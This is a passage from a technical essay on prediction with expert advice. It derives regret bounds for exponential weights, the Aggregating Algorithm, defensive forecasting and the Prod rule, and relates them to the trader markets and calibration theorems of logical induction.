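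1. After T days, expert i has weight e^(−ηL_i), and the total is at least the best expert's weight. So ln(W_T/W_0) ≥ −η min_i L_i − ln N.
2. On day t, let v_i be expert i's share of the total weight. Then W_t/W_{t−1} = Σ_i v_i e^(−ηℓ(q_i, y)). An inequality due to Hoeffding bounds the logarithm of this sum by −η Σ_i v_i ℓ(q_i, y) + η²/8.
3. Since the loss is convex, the loss of the average forecast is at most the average loss, so ln(W_t/W_{t−1}) ≤ −ηℓ(p_t, y_t) + η²/8.
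4. Adding this up over T days and comparing it with step 1 gives R_T ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

A high learning rate makes the first term small and the second large. The two terms are equal at η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives the earlier bound of √(T ln N / 2). With 100 experts and 10,000 days, this learning rate is about 0.06, so an expert's weight falls by about 6% on a day when it has the maximum loss of 1. If T isn't known in advance, the learner can use √(8 ln N / t) on day t instead.

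If the best expert's total loss L* is small, a different learning rate improves the bound to √(2L* ln N) + ln N. For L* = 50 and 100 experts, the bound is about 26, however many days pass. Choosing this rate requires knowing L* in advance, but a learner that doesn't know L* can adjust the rate along the way, which only about doubles the bound.

### Losses for which regret does not grow with time

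The Kelly market is the exponential weights algorithm with logarithmic loss and η = 1, since e^(−ℓ) is then the probability that the expert gave to the outcome. The sum in step 2 of the proof equals the probability of the outcome implied by the price, so W_t/W_{t−1} is exactly e^(−ℓ(p_t, y_t)) and there is no daily error of η²/8.

Vovk's Aggregating Algorithm, which dates from 1990, extends this to other losses. Instead of always taking the weighted average, the learner looks for any forecast p that satisfies

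ℓ(p, y) ≤ −(1/η) ln Σ_i v_i e^(−ηℓ(q_i, y)) for both y = 0 and y = 1.

A loss is η-mixable if such a p exists for all weights and expert forecasts. The right-hand side is −(1/η) ln(W_t/W_{t−1}), and its sum over all days is at most L_i + (ln N)/η for every expert i. For an η-mixable loss, the regret is therefore at most (ln N)/η, however long the game lasts.

| Loss and forecasting rule | η | Regret bound | 100 experts, 10,000 days |
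|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, weighted average | 1 | ln N | 4.6 |
| Squared, weighted average | ½ | 2 ln N | 9.2 |
| Squared, Aggregating Algorithm | 2 | ½ ln N | 2.3 |
| Absolute, weighted average | √(8 ln N / T) | √(T ln N / 2) | 152 |

For squared loss, the weighted average is not the best forecast. The Aggregating Algorithm with η = 2 instead forecasts

p = ½ + ¼ ln( Σ_i v_i e^(−2(1 − q_i)²) / Σ_i v_i e^(−2q_i²) ),

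cut off at 0 and 1. For equally weighted forecasts of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, this is 0.519, slightly below the average of 0.533. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi note that no formula that uses only the weighted average can achieve the better bound, so the learner has to know how the forecasts are spread.

Absolute loss is not mixable for any η. Take two experts with equal weights that forecast 0 and 1. The learner's best choice is 0.5, which has a loss of ½ either way. The condition then requires (1 + e^(−η))/2 ≤ e^(−η/2), but the average of 1 and e^(−η) is always greater than e^(−η/2). *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997) shows that no learner can avoid an excess loss over the best expert that grows with √T. In the proof, the experts' forecasts and the outcomes are independent coin flips. Every learner then has an expected loss of T/2, while the luckiest of the N experts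 does better by an amount that grows with √T.

*Constant Regret, Generalized Mixability, and Mirror Descent* (Mhammedi, 2018) studies a family of algorithms that generalises the Aggregating Algorithm by replacing the entropy function behind its weight update. The Aggregating Algorithm has the lowest worst-case regret in the family, and the others achieve constant regret only for losses that are already mixable.

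### Kelly bettors as traders

Garrabrant and colleagues write that their use of a prediction market "bears heavy resemblance" to the market of Beygelzimer and colleagues, and they present logical induction as an extension of the idea to every sentence of a formal language. But a Kelly bettor doesn't quite fit their definition of a trader, because the bettor's order grows without limit as the price approaches 0 or 1. With a dollar and a forecast of 0.5, the bettor orders about 500 shares at a price of 0.001. At a price of 0 the order is undefined, so it is not continuous over the whole range of prices. A trader in logical induction may build its order from prices and rational numbers by addition, multiplication and taking the larger of two values, but it may divide only in the form 1/max(1, x).

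Clipping the denominator solves this. Each trader orders K(q − p)/max(ε, p(1 − p)) shares, for some small positive ε. The orders still have a common denominator, so the clearing price is the same weighted average as before. If every forecast lies between δ and 1 − δ, so does the price, and setting ε = δ(1 − δ) ensures that clipping doesn't change the trades made at that price.

Forecasts within δ of 0 or 1 must first be moved to δ or 1 − δ. This raises a trader's logarithmic loss by at most −ln(1 − δ) on any day. If δ = 1/(t + 1)² on day t, these increases total at most ln 2 over all days, because the product of the factors 1 − 1/(t + 1)² never falls below ½. The market's regret against the original forecasts is therefore at most ln N + ln 2.

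A Kelly bettor never risks more than its current wealth, so Budgeter does not change the bettor's orders. The earlier profit cap therefore applies to the Kelly bettors themselves, and none of them exploits the market.

This protection covers the betting rules on the list but not every way of betting on the same forecasts. Suppose the market has two Kelly bettors, one that always forecasts 0.8 and one that always forecasts 0.5, and 13 of every 20 sentences are true. Over every 20 days, the logarithmic loss is about 14.2 for the first trader and 13.9 for the second, so wealth gradually moves to the second trader and the price approaches 50 cents. The regret never exceeds ln 2, but a trader that isn't on the list and buys 0.8 − p shares each day exploits the market, just as it would at a constant price of 50 cents.

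The Kelly bettor with the forecast of 0.8 fails at these prices because it bets too much. At 50 cents it stakes 60% of its wealth every day. If it staked only a fifth of that, its wealth would grow by about 3% a day, and the price would have to rise. But it would then make the same bets as a full Kelly bettor with the forecast 0.16 + 0.8p, which depends on the price p.

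## What if the traders react to the price itself?

The market can only average forecasts that are fixed before the price is set. The fractional Kelly bettor's forecast, 0.16 + 0.8p, depends on the price p. If this bettor trades against an equally rich Kelly bettor that always forecasts 0.5, the price must satisfy p = (0.16 + 0.8p + 0.5)/2, which gives p = 0.55. Other traders have no forecast, only a rule for betting against errors in the prices.

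### Traders without a forecast

Suppose φ costs 45 cents and "not φ" costs 30 cents. Exactly one of them is true, so a trader that buys a share of each pays 75 cents and gets a dollar back. It makes 25 cents without knowing whether φ is true or what φ is about.

Averaging forecasts cannot remove this error. Suppose one forecaster gives φ a probability of 0.6 and "not φ" 0.2, while another gives them 0.3 and 0.4. The first pair adds up to 0.8 and the second to 0.7, so whatever the weights, the averaged probabilities add up to between 0.7 and 0.8 instead of 1.

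In a market, a third trader can correct the error. Let p be the price of φ and q the price of "not φ". For each sentence, each forecaster orders a number of shares equal to its forecast minus the price. The third trader orders 4(1 − p − q) shares of each sentence, which raises the prices from 45 and 30 cents to 55 and 40 cents. It buys a fifth of a share of each and makes one cent. If it ordered 24(1 − p − q) shares instead, the prices would add up to 99 cents rather than 95.

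Garrabrant and colleagues consider this one of the key differences between logical induction and the usual ensemble methods, which combine the predictions of many models. In an ensemble, every expert has to predict the world, so an expert that knows only one logical relation has nothing to contribute. A trader with the same knowledge can still help, because it sees the prices that result from everyone's orders, including its own, and bets only where they violate that relation. Many such corrections can make the prices satisfy complicated relationships that no single trader knows. Garrabrant and colleagues offer this as speculation about why their framework works, but their proofs rely on such traders. For example, to show that prices become consistent in the limit, they use a trader for two sentences, φ and ψ, that cannot both be true. If "φ or ψ" costs less than the combined price of φ and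 ψ, the trader buys "φ or ψ" and sells φ and ψ.

The price and the traders' orders depend on each other. The market handles this circularity by requiring orders to vary continuously with the price, and the same idea works for expert advice.

### Second-guessing experts

In *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice*, Vovk (2007) lets each expert announce a continuous function g_i instead of a number. If the learner forecasts p, the expert's forecast is g_i(p). An ordinary expert is the special case in which g_i is constant.

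People tend to make forecasts too close to 0 or 1, and Vovk's example of a useful second-guessing expert moves such forecasts towards the middle. If a learner has small regret against this expert, moderating the learner's forecasts in the same way would not have improved them much. *Supermartingales in Prediction with Expert Advice* (Chernov, Kalnishkan and colleagues, 2010) gives an example from finance, in which a commercial bank with variable interest rates announces its rate as a function of the central bank's base rate before it knows what the base rate will be.

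If experts may react discontinuously to the learner's forecast, no useful bound is possible. In Dawid's example, the outcome is 1 when the learner's forecast is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Chernov and colleagues describe an expert that predicts by the same rule, so it has no loss, while the learner's loss grows in proportion to the number of days. Continuity doesn't help a learner that can only answer yes or no, because an expert can then always give the opposite answer. But if the learner may forecast any number between 0 and 1, the continuous version of this expert, g(p) = 1 − p, can't beat a learner that forecasts 0.5, because it then makes the same forecast.

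### Defensive forecasting

In defensive forecasting, the learner chooses the forecast at which a given betting strategy cannot gain, whatever the outcome. For squared loss, Vovk gives each expert an account that starts at 1. On a day with forecast p and outcome y, he multiplies the account of expert i by

e^(2[(p − y)² − (g_i(p) − y)²]).

Expert i's account grows when the expert does better than the learner. After T days it equals e^(2R_i), where R_i is the learner's regret against that expert. The learner therefore needs to keep all N accounts small, and Vovk proves in three steps that it can.

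1. Suppose for a moment that the sentence were true with probability p, the learner's own forecast. The expected value of the factor would then be at most 1. If x is the difference g_i(p) − p, this condition becomes p·e^(4(1 − p)x) + (1 − p)·e^(−4px) ≤ e^(2x²), which follows from Hoeffding's inequality.
2. Let A(p) be the change in the sum of all accounts if the sentence is true, and B(p) the change if it is false. By step 1, p·A(p) + (1 − p)·B(p) ≤ 0 for every p. The learner can always find a p at which neither A(p) nor B(p) is positive.
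3. The sum starts at N and never rises. Since no account is negative, no account can exceed N. So e^(2R_i) ≤ N, and the regret against every expert is at most ½ ln N.

A quantity with the property in step 1 is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value never exceeds its current value. The expectation uses the learner's forecasts as probabilities, but the truth values don't have to be random. The property is purely algebraic, and the bound holds for every sequence of outcomes.

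For step 2, Vovk uses a minimax theorem, which also works when there are more than two outcomes. With two outcomes, the argument for clearing prices is enough, with A(p) − B(p) in place of the combined order. If A(p) = B(p) for some p, both equal their weighted average, which is at most zero. If they are never equal, the learner can forecast 0 or 1.

*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) turns this argument into an algorithm that finds the forecast by repeated halving, as one might find a clearing price. It has the same regret bound as Vovk's proof and also covers second-guessing experts. For more general losses, Perdomo and Recht point to a similar method by Lee and colleagues (2022), whose regret grows at most in proportion to √(T ln N).

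### How it compares with the Aggregating Algorithm

The bound of ½ ln N is the same as that of the Aggregating Algorithm. If the experts are ordinary ones with forecasts q_i, even the forecasts are the same. Let v_i be expert i's share of the sum of all accounts. Then A(p) = B(p) means that

e^(2(1 − p)²) · Σ_i v_i e^(−2(1 − q_i)²) = e^(2p²) · Σ_i v_i e^(−2q_i²).

Taking logarithms and solving for p gives the Aggregating Algorithm's formula for squared loss.

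Chernov and colleagues show that defensive forecasting and the Aggregating Algorithm guarantee the same bound for any loss to which both apply. The Aggregating Algorithm applies whenever defensive forecasting does, and the converse holds under some extra conditions on the loss.

Defensive forecasting can handle second-guessing experts without any change, because step 2 only requires A and B to be continuous. The Aggregating Algorithm is harder to adapt because it calculates its forecast from the experts' forecasts, which are now unknown until the learner has made its own. Vovk thought it unclear whether the algorithm could handle such experts, but three years later Chernov and colleagues showed that it can. The learner's forecast appears on both sides of the algorithm's equation, and a fixed point theorem guarantees a solution, with the same regret bound as before.

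In the simplest case, logarithmic loss, Vovk's factor is g_i(p)/p if the sentence is true and (1 − g_i(p))/(1 − p) if it is false, so each account equals the wealth of a Kelly bettor. The learner's forecast p solves p = Σ_i v_i g_i(p), and the regret is at most ln N. For example, suppose one expert always forecasts 0.9 and another forecasts 0.25 + 0.5p, which is halfway between the learner's forecast and 0.5. With equal weights, the learner forecasts about 0.767, the average of the first expert's 0.9 and the second's 0.633.

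### The same step in MarketMaker

MarketMaker's search for a clearing price is a case of step 2. A combined trader that orders D(p) shares gains A(p) = D(p)(1 − p) if the sentence is true and B(p) = −D(p)·p if it is false. Its expected gain under the probability p is zero, and A(p) − B(p) = D(p), so the combined order is zero at any price where A and B are equal.

In a market that clears at a price strictly between 0 and 1, the money one trader loses always goes to other traders. Vovk's accounts for squared loss are not sums of money, and no bet on the sentence has their payoffs. For example, when two equally weighted experts forecast 0 and 1, the learner forecasts 0.5, and the sum of the accounts falls by about 6% whether the sentence is true or false.

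Unlike budgets, the accounts also change an expert's influence after every forecast. The market can have the same advantage if it lets traders stake a fraction of their wealth.

### A profit bound from wealth

Suppose again that everyone learns each sentence's truth value before the next day's trading. Each trader has an order s_i,t(p) that is continuous in the price and never exceeds one share in either direction. It starts with wealth K_i,0 = 1. Instead of the original order, the market carries out the order η·K_i,t−1·s_i,t(p), where η is a fixed number between 0 and ½. The trader's wealth becomes

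K_i,t = K_i,t−1 · (1 + η·s_i,t(p_t)·(y_t − p_t)).

The market sets p_t at a clearing price for these orders. Let G_i be the profit trader i would have made over T days with its original orders at these prices. A bound on G_i follows in three steps.

1. At a clearing price the traders gain nothing as a group, so their total wealth never exceeds its starting value of N. Each factor is at least ½, so nobody's wealth becomes negative. Hence K_i,T ≤ N for every trader.
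2. Write z_t for the original order's profit on day t, which lies between −1 and 1. Since ln(1 + x) ≥ x − x² for all x ≥ −½, the logarithm of K_i,T is at least ηG_i − η²Q_i, where Q_i is the sum of the squares z_t².
3. Combining the two gives ηG_i − η²Q_i ≤ ln N. Dividing by η and using Q_i ≤ T gives G_i ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT.

If T is at least 4 ln N, the market can choose η = √(ln N / T), and then

G_i ≤ 2√(T ln N).

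With 100 traders and 10,000 days, no trader makes more than $429, or about 4.3 cents a day. Over a million days, the limit is $4,292, or less than half a cent a day. If T isn't known in advance, the market can restart with a smaller η each time the number of days doubles, which raises the bound only by a constant factor.

This way of updating wealth is the Prod rule from *Improved Second-Order Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz, 2008). In that paper, a forecaster spreads its weight over N actions and receives the weighted average of their payoffs. The paper proves that the forecaster's total payoff falls short of any action's total by at most (ln N)/η + ηQ, where Q is the sum of that action's squared payoffs. Here the actions are the traders. The Prod rule alone ensures only that the weighted mixture of traders earns nearly as much as the best trader.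 At the clearing price, the mixture earns nothing, so the best trader cannot earn much.

Hedge would multiply the weight by e^(ηz) instead of 1 + ηz. The Hedge factor is larger unless z = 0, so the total weight could rise even at a clearing price. The Prod factor also has the advantage that a trader can obtain it by betting a fixed fraction of its wealth.

The rule also makes every trader a second-guessing expert, even one without any forecast. Let

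g_i(p) = p + η·s_i(p)·p(1 − p).

Then g_i(p)/p = 1 + η·s_i(p)(1 − p) and (1 − g_i(p))/(1 − p) = 1 − η·s_i(p)·p. The trader's wealth is multiplied by the first ratio if the sentence is true and by the second if it is false. These ratios are also Vovk's factors for logarithmic loss. A trader that buys one share at a price of 0.5 with η = 0.1 therefore acts as an expert that forecasts 0.525. The bound K_i ≤ N is equivalent to the price having regret of at most ln N against this expert.

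### A different stake for each trader

A single value of η works badly for some traders. For example, a trader that is active on only 100 of 10,000 days has a Q_i of at most 100. With 100 traders and the η chosen above, about 0.021, its profit limit is $217, whereas η = 0.21 would lower the limit to $43.

*A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses* (2014) develops a version of the Prod rule with a separate η for each expert. The market's proof holds unchanged if each trader stakes its own fraction η_i. We don't need to know the right fraction, because the market can enter every trader six times, with η = ½, ¼, and so on down to 1/64. This replaces ln N by ln 6N. The profit limit is then about $51 for the trader with 100 active days, and it rises from $429 to about $517 for a trader that is active every day.

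Perdomo and Recht describe a rule that doesn't need η. Applied to the market, it weights each trader by its past profit, even if that profit is negative. The price clears the combined order Σ_i G_i,t−1·s_i,t(p). If a trader with past profit G makes z today, the square of its total profit changes by 2Gz + z². At the clearing price, the terms 2Gz add up to at most zero, so the sum of all squared profits grows by at most N a day. After T days, no trader has gained or lost more than √(NT).

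With 100 traders and 10,000 days, this limit is $1,000, which is worse than $429. It is the smaller of the two limits only when there are two to eight traders. But it also limits the traders' losses, and setting the prices doesn't require knowing T.

Perdomo and Recht's simplest example shows that such a guarantee can mean little if the list of traders is poor. Suppose the only trader buys one share every day. The rule can then set the first price to 0 and each later price to the previous sentence's truth value, and the trader will never get more than a dollar ahead. But if true and false sentences alternate, beginning with a true one, every price is as wrong as possible.

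### From profit to squared loss

If a trader has a forecast q, possibly one that depends on the price, and orders q − p shares, its profit also determines the regret. By the identity from the first section,

(p − y)² − (q − y)² = 2(q − p)(y − p) − (q − p)².

The left-hand side is the day's regret in squared loss. On the right, (q − p)(y − p) is the trader's profit z, and z² is never more than (q − p)². The day's regret is therefore at most 2z − z². With η = ½, step 3 of the wealth proof gives ½Σz − ¼Σz² ≤ ln N, and multiplying by 4 gives

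R_T ≤ 4 ln N.

The regret doesn't grow with T, even though the profit bound does, because the term (q − p)² offsets that growth. With 100 traders, the regret is at most 18.4.

The market can even use η = 1 for these traders. Let d = |q − p| and e = |y − p|. We need ln(1 + z) ≥ z − ½d².

- If the trader gains, then z = de, and ln(1 + z) ≥ z − ½z² ≥ z − ½d².
- If the trader loses, then z = −de. Its forecast and the truth value lie on opposite sides of the price, so d + e ≤ 1. The power series of the logarithm gives ln(1 − de) ≥ −de − ½(de)²/(1 − de). The last term is at most ½d² because e² ≤ 1 − de.

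Summing over all days gives Σz − ½Σd² ≤ ln N, so the regret is at most 2 ln N, or 9.2 with 100 traders. If the forecasts don't depend on the price, the price is their average weighted by the traders' wealth, and averaging with exponential weights has the same 2 ln N bound. Defensive forecasting has a smaller bound, 2.3 with 100 traders.

The new wealth rule also corrects the failure of the two Kelly bettors with forecasts of 0.8 and 0.5. There, 65% of the sentences were true, but the price approached 50 cents, and a trader that ordered 0.8 − p shares could make money forever. Now put that trader on the list together with one that orders 0.5 − p shares. If w is the first trader's share of the wealth, the price is 0.5 + 0.3w, and after each day it moves by

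0.09·η·w(1 − w)·(y − p).

The price rises after a true sentence and falls after a false one, and these movements balance only when the price is about 65 cents. At that price, neither trader's order makes a profit on average, apart from the effect of small fluctuations, which shrink with η. Even if the second trader starts with nearly all the wealth, so that the price starts near 50 cents, the price ends up near 65 cents.

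### Why a constant cap and a √T bound don't conflict

The market with budgets caps a trader's profit at a constant, but only if the trader's net worth never falls below some limit −b. The bound from the Prod rule grows with √T and covers every trader that orders at most one share a day, however much it loses.

For example, suppose the price stays at 50 cents and the truth values behave like fair coin flips. A trader that buys one share every day is typically about $50 ahead or behind after 10,000 days, and about $500 after a million. Over time, both its largest profit and its largest loss grow without bound. The trader doesn't exploit the market, and its profit satisfies the √T bound even though no constant bounds it.

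The Prod rule also caps the total profit of some traders with bounded losses at a constant, which is lower than the cap from budgets. If a trader never has a losing day, its daily profit z lies between 0 and 1, where ln(1 + ηz) ≥ z·ln(1 + η). Its total profit is therefore at most ln N / ln(1 + η). With 100 traders and η = ½, the cap is $11.36, compared with $99 for a budget of $1.

The trader that bets on the prices of φ and "not φ" is of this kind. Suppose it trades a new pair of sentences every day and orders 1 − p − q shares of each, where p and q are their prices. It gains (1 − p − q)² dollars a day, whichever sentence is true. The proof also holds for trades in several sentences, as long as no trader can gain or lose more than a dollar a day in total. The sum of the two prices can therefore differ from $1 by 10 cents or more on at most 1,135 days. With budgets of $1, the limit is 9,900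 days.

But a trader can have bounded losses and still lose money on infinitely many days. Suppose a trader alternately gains 60 cents and loses 50 cents. Its net worth never falls below zero and grows without limit, so it exploits the market. With η = ½, the Prod rule multiplies its wealth by 1.3 × 0.75 = 0.975 every two days, so it gradually loses its influence on the price. With η = 0.1, the factor would be about 1.007, so its wealth would grow until the price had to change. A smaller η doesn't solve the problem completely, because a bound proportional to √T still allows a profit that grows slowly without limit. The Prod rule is therefore not enough to prove that the market meets the logical induction criterion, even for a fixed list of traders, and the proof needs the budgets.

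Over any realistic period, however, the √T bound is often the smaller one, as these figures for 100 traders show.

| Budget b | Constant cap, (10/3)·N·b² | Days until 2√(T ln N) exceeds the cap |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $333 | about 6,000 |
| $32 | about $341,000 | about 6.3 billion |

One market can provide both guarantees because a weighted sum of finitely many continuous supermartingales, with positive weights, is also a continuous supermartingale. Chernov and colleagues note this in *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009) and use it to compete with N experts in logarithmic and squared loss at the same time. This raises the regret bound by less than 0.7 for logarithmic loss and less than 0.4 for squared loss.

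The budgeted copies start with $1.50 in the combined trader's accounts, as before, and the N traders that follow the Prod rule start with 1/N dollars each. The price clears the orders of both groups together, so their total wealth never exceeds $2.50. A copy with budget b has a weight of 3/(4b²N), so its profit still cannot exceed (10/3)·N·b². In the profit limit for the traders that follow the Prod rule, ln N becomes ln(2.5N), which raises the limit from $429 to $470 with 100 traders and 10,000 days.

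## How well calibrated are the prices, and relative to what?

Prices are calibrated if about 80% of the sentences priced near 80 cents turn out to be true, and likewise at every other price. The limits on traders' profits imply something like this, because if prices are too low on average over some set of days, a trader that buys on exactly those days makes money. Calibration therefore depends on which sets of days the traders on the list can pick out.

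### A calibration test as a pair of traders

A calibration test gives each day t a weight w_t(p) between 0 and 1. The weight may depend on the sentence, on past days and, as long as it does so continuously, on the price p. After T days, the total bias under the test is

B = Σ_t w_t(p_t) · (y_t − p_t).

B is positive if the prices were too low on the selected days and negative if they were too high. A trader that buys w_t(p) shares each day makes a profit of exactly B, and a trader that sells w_t(p) shares makes −B. If neither profit can exceed C, then B lies between −C and C.

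Suppose everyone learns each truth value before the next day's trading, and the market has four tests. The first gives every day a weight of 1. The second selects sentences about the digits of π, which come up on 400 of 10,000 days. The third tests high prices. Its weight is 0 up to 70 cents, rises steadily to 1 at 75 cents, and stays there. The fourth tests low prices and mirrors the third below 30 cents. Four tests make N = 8 traders, so by the earlier profit limit of 2√(T ln N), no test's total bias exceeds 288 over 10,000 days, or 0.029 a day. If 60% of the sentences are true, the average price is therefore between 57 and 63 cents.

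A limit of 288 is nearly useless for the test about π, since it allows a bias of 0.72 on each of the 400 days. But a trader that is active on only m days has a smaller profit limit, (ln N)/η + ηm, where η is the fraction of its wealth it stakes. With η = 0.014, which suits 10,000 days, the limit is 150, or 0.375 per active day. With η = 0.072, which suits 400 days, the limit is 58, or 0.144 per active day.

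| Days on which the test is active | Total bias at most | Per active day |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 288 | 0.029 |
| 2,500 | 144 | 0.058 |
| 400 | 58 | 0.144 |
| 100 | 29 | 0.29 |
| 25 | 14 | 0.58 |

Each row assumes the best η for that number of days. Even so, for a pattern that comes up 25 times, the average price can be 30 cents when 85% of the sentences are true. With eight or fewer active days, the limit exceeds 1 per day, which is larger than any possible bias. Adding tests weakens the guarantee much less than rarity does. With 4,000 tests instead of four, the limit on total bias over 400 active days only about doubles, to 120.

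Part of this looseness is unavoidable, because a small number of cases provides little evidence. If 400 sentences behave like fair coin flips and the price is always 50 cents, the total bias is typically about 10 in either direction. The limit of 58 is nearly six times that.

One market can handle both common and rare patterns if it enters each trader with six different stakes, as before. The limits for the four tests are then about 404 over 10,000 active days and 81 over 400. When the list of tests is short, Perdomo and Recht's rule, which weights traders by their past profit, gives a lower limit for common patterns. It needs only one trader per test because it limits losses as well as profits. With four tests, it keeps every total bias below √(4T), or 200 over 10,000 days. For up to 13 tests, the rule's limit is smaller than 2√(T ln N).

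### Fuzzy and sharp price bins

To check calibration at every price level, we can sort days into bins by price. A sharp bin counts a day fully or not at all, so a bin from 40 to 50 cents counts a day with a price of 49.9 cents and ignores one with a price of 50.1. A fuzzy bin has sloping edges, so the weight it gives a day is a continuous function of the price and a trader can use it.

One convenient set has eleven fuzzy bins centred at 0, 10, 20, ..., 100 cents. A price of 43 cents counts 0.7 towards the bin at 40 and 0.3 towards the bin at 50, and the weights always add up to 1. Under Perdomo and Recht's rule, the market clears the order Σ_j B_j w_j(p), where B_j is the bias in bin j so far. At a clearing price, the sum of the squared biases grows by at most 1 a day, so after 10,000 days no bin has a total bias above 100, however many bins of this kind there are. Twenty-two traders with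 equal stakes would guarantee a looser limit of 352.

Sharp bins give a different result for Dawid's outcomes, where the sentence is true if the forecast is below 0.5 and false otherwise. If two sharp bins meet at 0.5, the forecast is too low by more than 0.5 on every day in the lower bin and too high by at least 0.5 on every day in the upper bin. One of the bins contains at least 5,000 of the 10,000 days, so its total bias is at least 2,500. This holds for every forecaster whose forecast an opponent can work out in advance. Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration*, state the general result as a game against an opponent who picks the data: if the forecaster may not randomise, there are always data for which it does poorly.

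The limits for fuzzy tests do not depend on how steep the bins' edges are. Even if the two bins blend into each other only between 49.9 and 50.1 cents, the limit is still 2√(T ln 4), about 235. On Dawid's outcomes, the price then moves into this narrow range and stays there, sometimes just below 50 cents and sometimes just above. About half of the sentences are true, so the fuzzy test detects little miscalibration.

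### Randomised forecasts

The opponent's strategy requires knowing the forecast. If the forecaster draws its forecast at random after the opponent has fixed the outcome, *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) shows that the forecast probabilities can come arbitrarily close to the observed frequencies, whatever the outcomes. Very little randomness is enough, because the algorithm in Foster's *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (1999) randomises only between two forecasts that are very close together.

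A market can use the same idea when its traders have sharp tests. Let it choose prices from a grid with spacing ε. If the combined order D is positive at price 0 and negative at price 1, there are neighbouring grid prices a and b at which it changes from positive to zero or negative. The market sets the price to a with probability λ and to b otherwise, choosing λ so that the expected order is zero:

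λD(a) + (1 − λ)D(b) = 0.

The traders' combined expected gain is then λD(a)(b − a), whatever the truth value. This is at most ε/2 if no combined order exceeds one share. For example, suppose the only trader buys one share if the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise. If the market sets a price of 49 or 50 cents with equal probability, the trader makes half a cent on average. If the truth value could depend on the price, the trader could make at least 50 cents a day.

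Including this gain in the wealth argument adds εT/2 to the limit on the expected size of each bias, and the tests can now be sharp. For four tests over 10,000 days, the limit rises from 288 to 338 with a grid of one cent, or to 293 with a grid of a tenth of a cent.

Randomising does not help with a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, because its truth value depends on the price the market draws. Only fuzzy tests are possible for such sentences. The digits of π don't depend on prices, so the market can use sharp bins for them.

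### What a full logical inductor guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues prove two theorems of this kind for logical inductors. Both concern a sequence of sentences that a program can generate efficiently, each of which can be proved or disproved from the axioms.

Recurring Calibration concerns days when the price falls in a fuzzy bin, an interval from a to b. Each day has a weight, which is 0 if that day's price is outside the interval and rises to 1 just inside the edges. Suppose the weights add up to infinity, so that prices keep returning to the interval. If the weighted frequency of true sentences converges, its limit is between a and b. If it doesn't converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to some value between a and b infinitely often.

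Recurring Unbiasedness extends this to every weighting that a program can compute efficiently as a continuous function of the prices so far, as long as the weights add up to infinity. The weighted average of price minus truth value comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, and if it converges, its limit is zero. With a weight of 1 on every day, the average price therefore matches the frequency of true sentences, if that frequency converges. Recurring Calibration is the case where the weights are those of a price bin.

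No finite market has this coverage, but neither theorem gives a rate of convergence, so a logical inductor may be badly biased on the first trillion cases of a pattern. For a test on its list, the finite market's bound on bias applies after 400 cases and shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of cases.

Garrabrant and colleagues use a sequence of sentences in clusters to explain why the theorems are stated with "infinitely often". The clusters contain 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences. The sentences in each cluster are all true or all false, depending on whether some extremely late digit of π is even. Someone who cannot compute these digits should give every sentence a probability of 50%. But if the cluster of 1,000 comes out true, the total bias on day 1,111 is at least 444, or 0.4 per sentence. The next cluster, of 10,000, may push the average bias just as far the other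 way. The frequency of true sentences swings back and forth forever, so the reasoner looks well calibrated only now and then, even though its probabilities are sensible.

With same-day settlement this can't happen, because settling the first sentence of a cluster reveals the truth values of all the others. A market with just one test, which weights every day equally, has a total bias of at most 56 by day 1,111. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove ordinary convergence when truth values become known soon enough.

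### Calibration without accuracy

Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. The first alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right. The second says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has an average squared loss of 0 and the second has 0.25.

The squared loss splits into two parts that show why. Group the days by forecast, and take a group with forecast c in which a fraction a of the outcomes were true. Its average squared loss is

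(c − a)² + a(1 − a).

Calibration makes the first term small but does not reduce the second, which measures how mixed the outcomes are within a group. A forecaster that always gives the long-run average puts all days into a single group. Its first term is zero, so it passes every test based only on prices.

A forecaster can improve its calibration by making worse forecasts. Garrabrant and colleagues mention a reasoner that assigns 80% to sentences it knows to be true. Suppose only 70 of 100 sentences it gave 80% were true. If it now gives 80% to another 50 sentences it knows to be true, 120 of the 150 are true, which is exactly 80%. Recurring Unbiasedness catches this if an efficient program can recognise the obvious sentences, because their prices are too low on average.

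For alternating sentences, a finite market can add one test for odd-numbered days and another for even-numbered days. At a constant price of 50 cents, the trader that buys on odd days would gain 50 cents each time. With only these two tests, the total bias on 5,000 odd days is at most 167, so the average price is at least 96.7 cents on odd days and at most 3.3 cents on even days. Small bias implies accuracy here because each test selects only true sentences or only false ones. If a test selects a mixture, the market can satisfy it by pricing every selected sentence at the fraction that are true.

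Traders with forecasts solve the problem more generally. A trader with forecast q that orders q − p shares is like a calibration test whose weight can be negative. By the earlier identity for squared loss, limiting its profit also limits the regret against its forecast. Suppose one such trader joins the four tests and forecasts 1 on odd days and 0 on even days. It stakes its orders with η = 1, while the test traders keep their small stakes. With nine traders, the prices have a total squared loss of at most 2 ln 9, or about 4.4, over 10,000 days, compared with 2,500 for a constant price of 50 cents. The extra trader raises the limit on each test's total bias only from 288 to 296.

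### Algorithms for finite families of tests

*High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2023) also splits each test into two experts, one for each direction of bias, and runs a multiplicative weights algorithm on all the experts. Each day the learner solves a minimax problem to find a probability distribution over forecasts under which the weighted experts gain almost nothing, whatever the outcome. It then draws its forecast from that distribution. Because the forecasts are random, the tests can be sharp.

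For yes-or-no events and M tests, the expected size of the total bias on a test with m active days is at most a constant times

ln(2MT) + √(m ln(2MT)).

This holds for all the tests at once, and nobody has to know in advance how often each will be active. For M = 4, T = 10,000 and m = 400, the expression is about 79, close to the 81 from entering each trader six times, but Noarov and colleagues don't specify the constant that multiplies it. Up to logarithmic terms, no method could do better even if the outcomes came from a fixed random process. The forecasts can also pass the tests and have a squared loss nearly as low as the best model's in a given collection.

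### How fast calibration can improve

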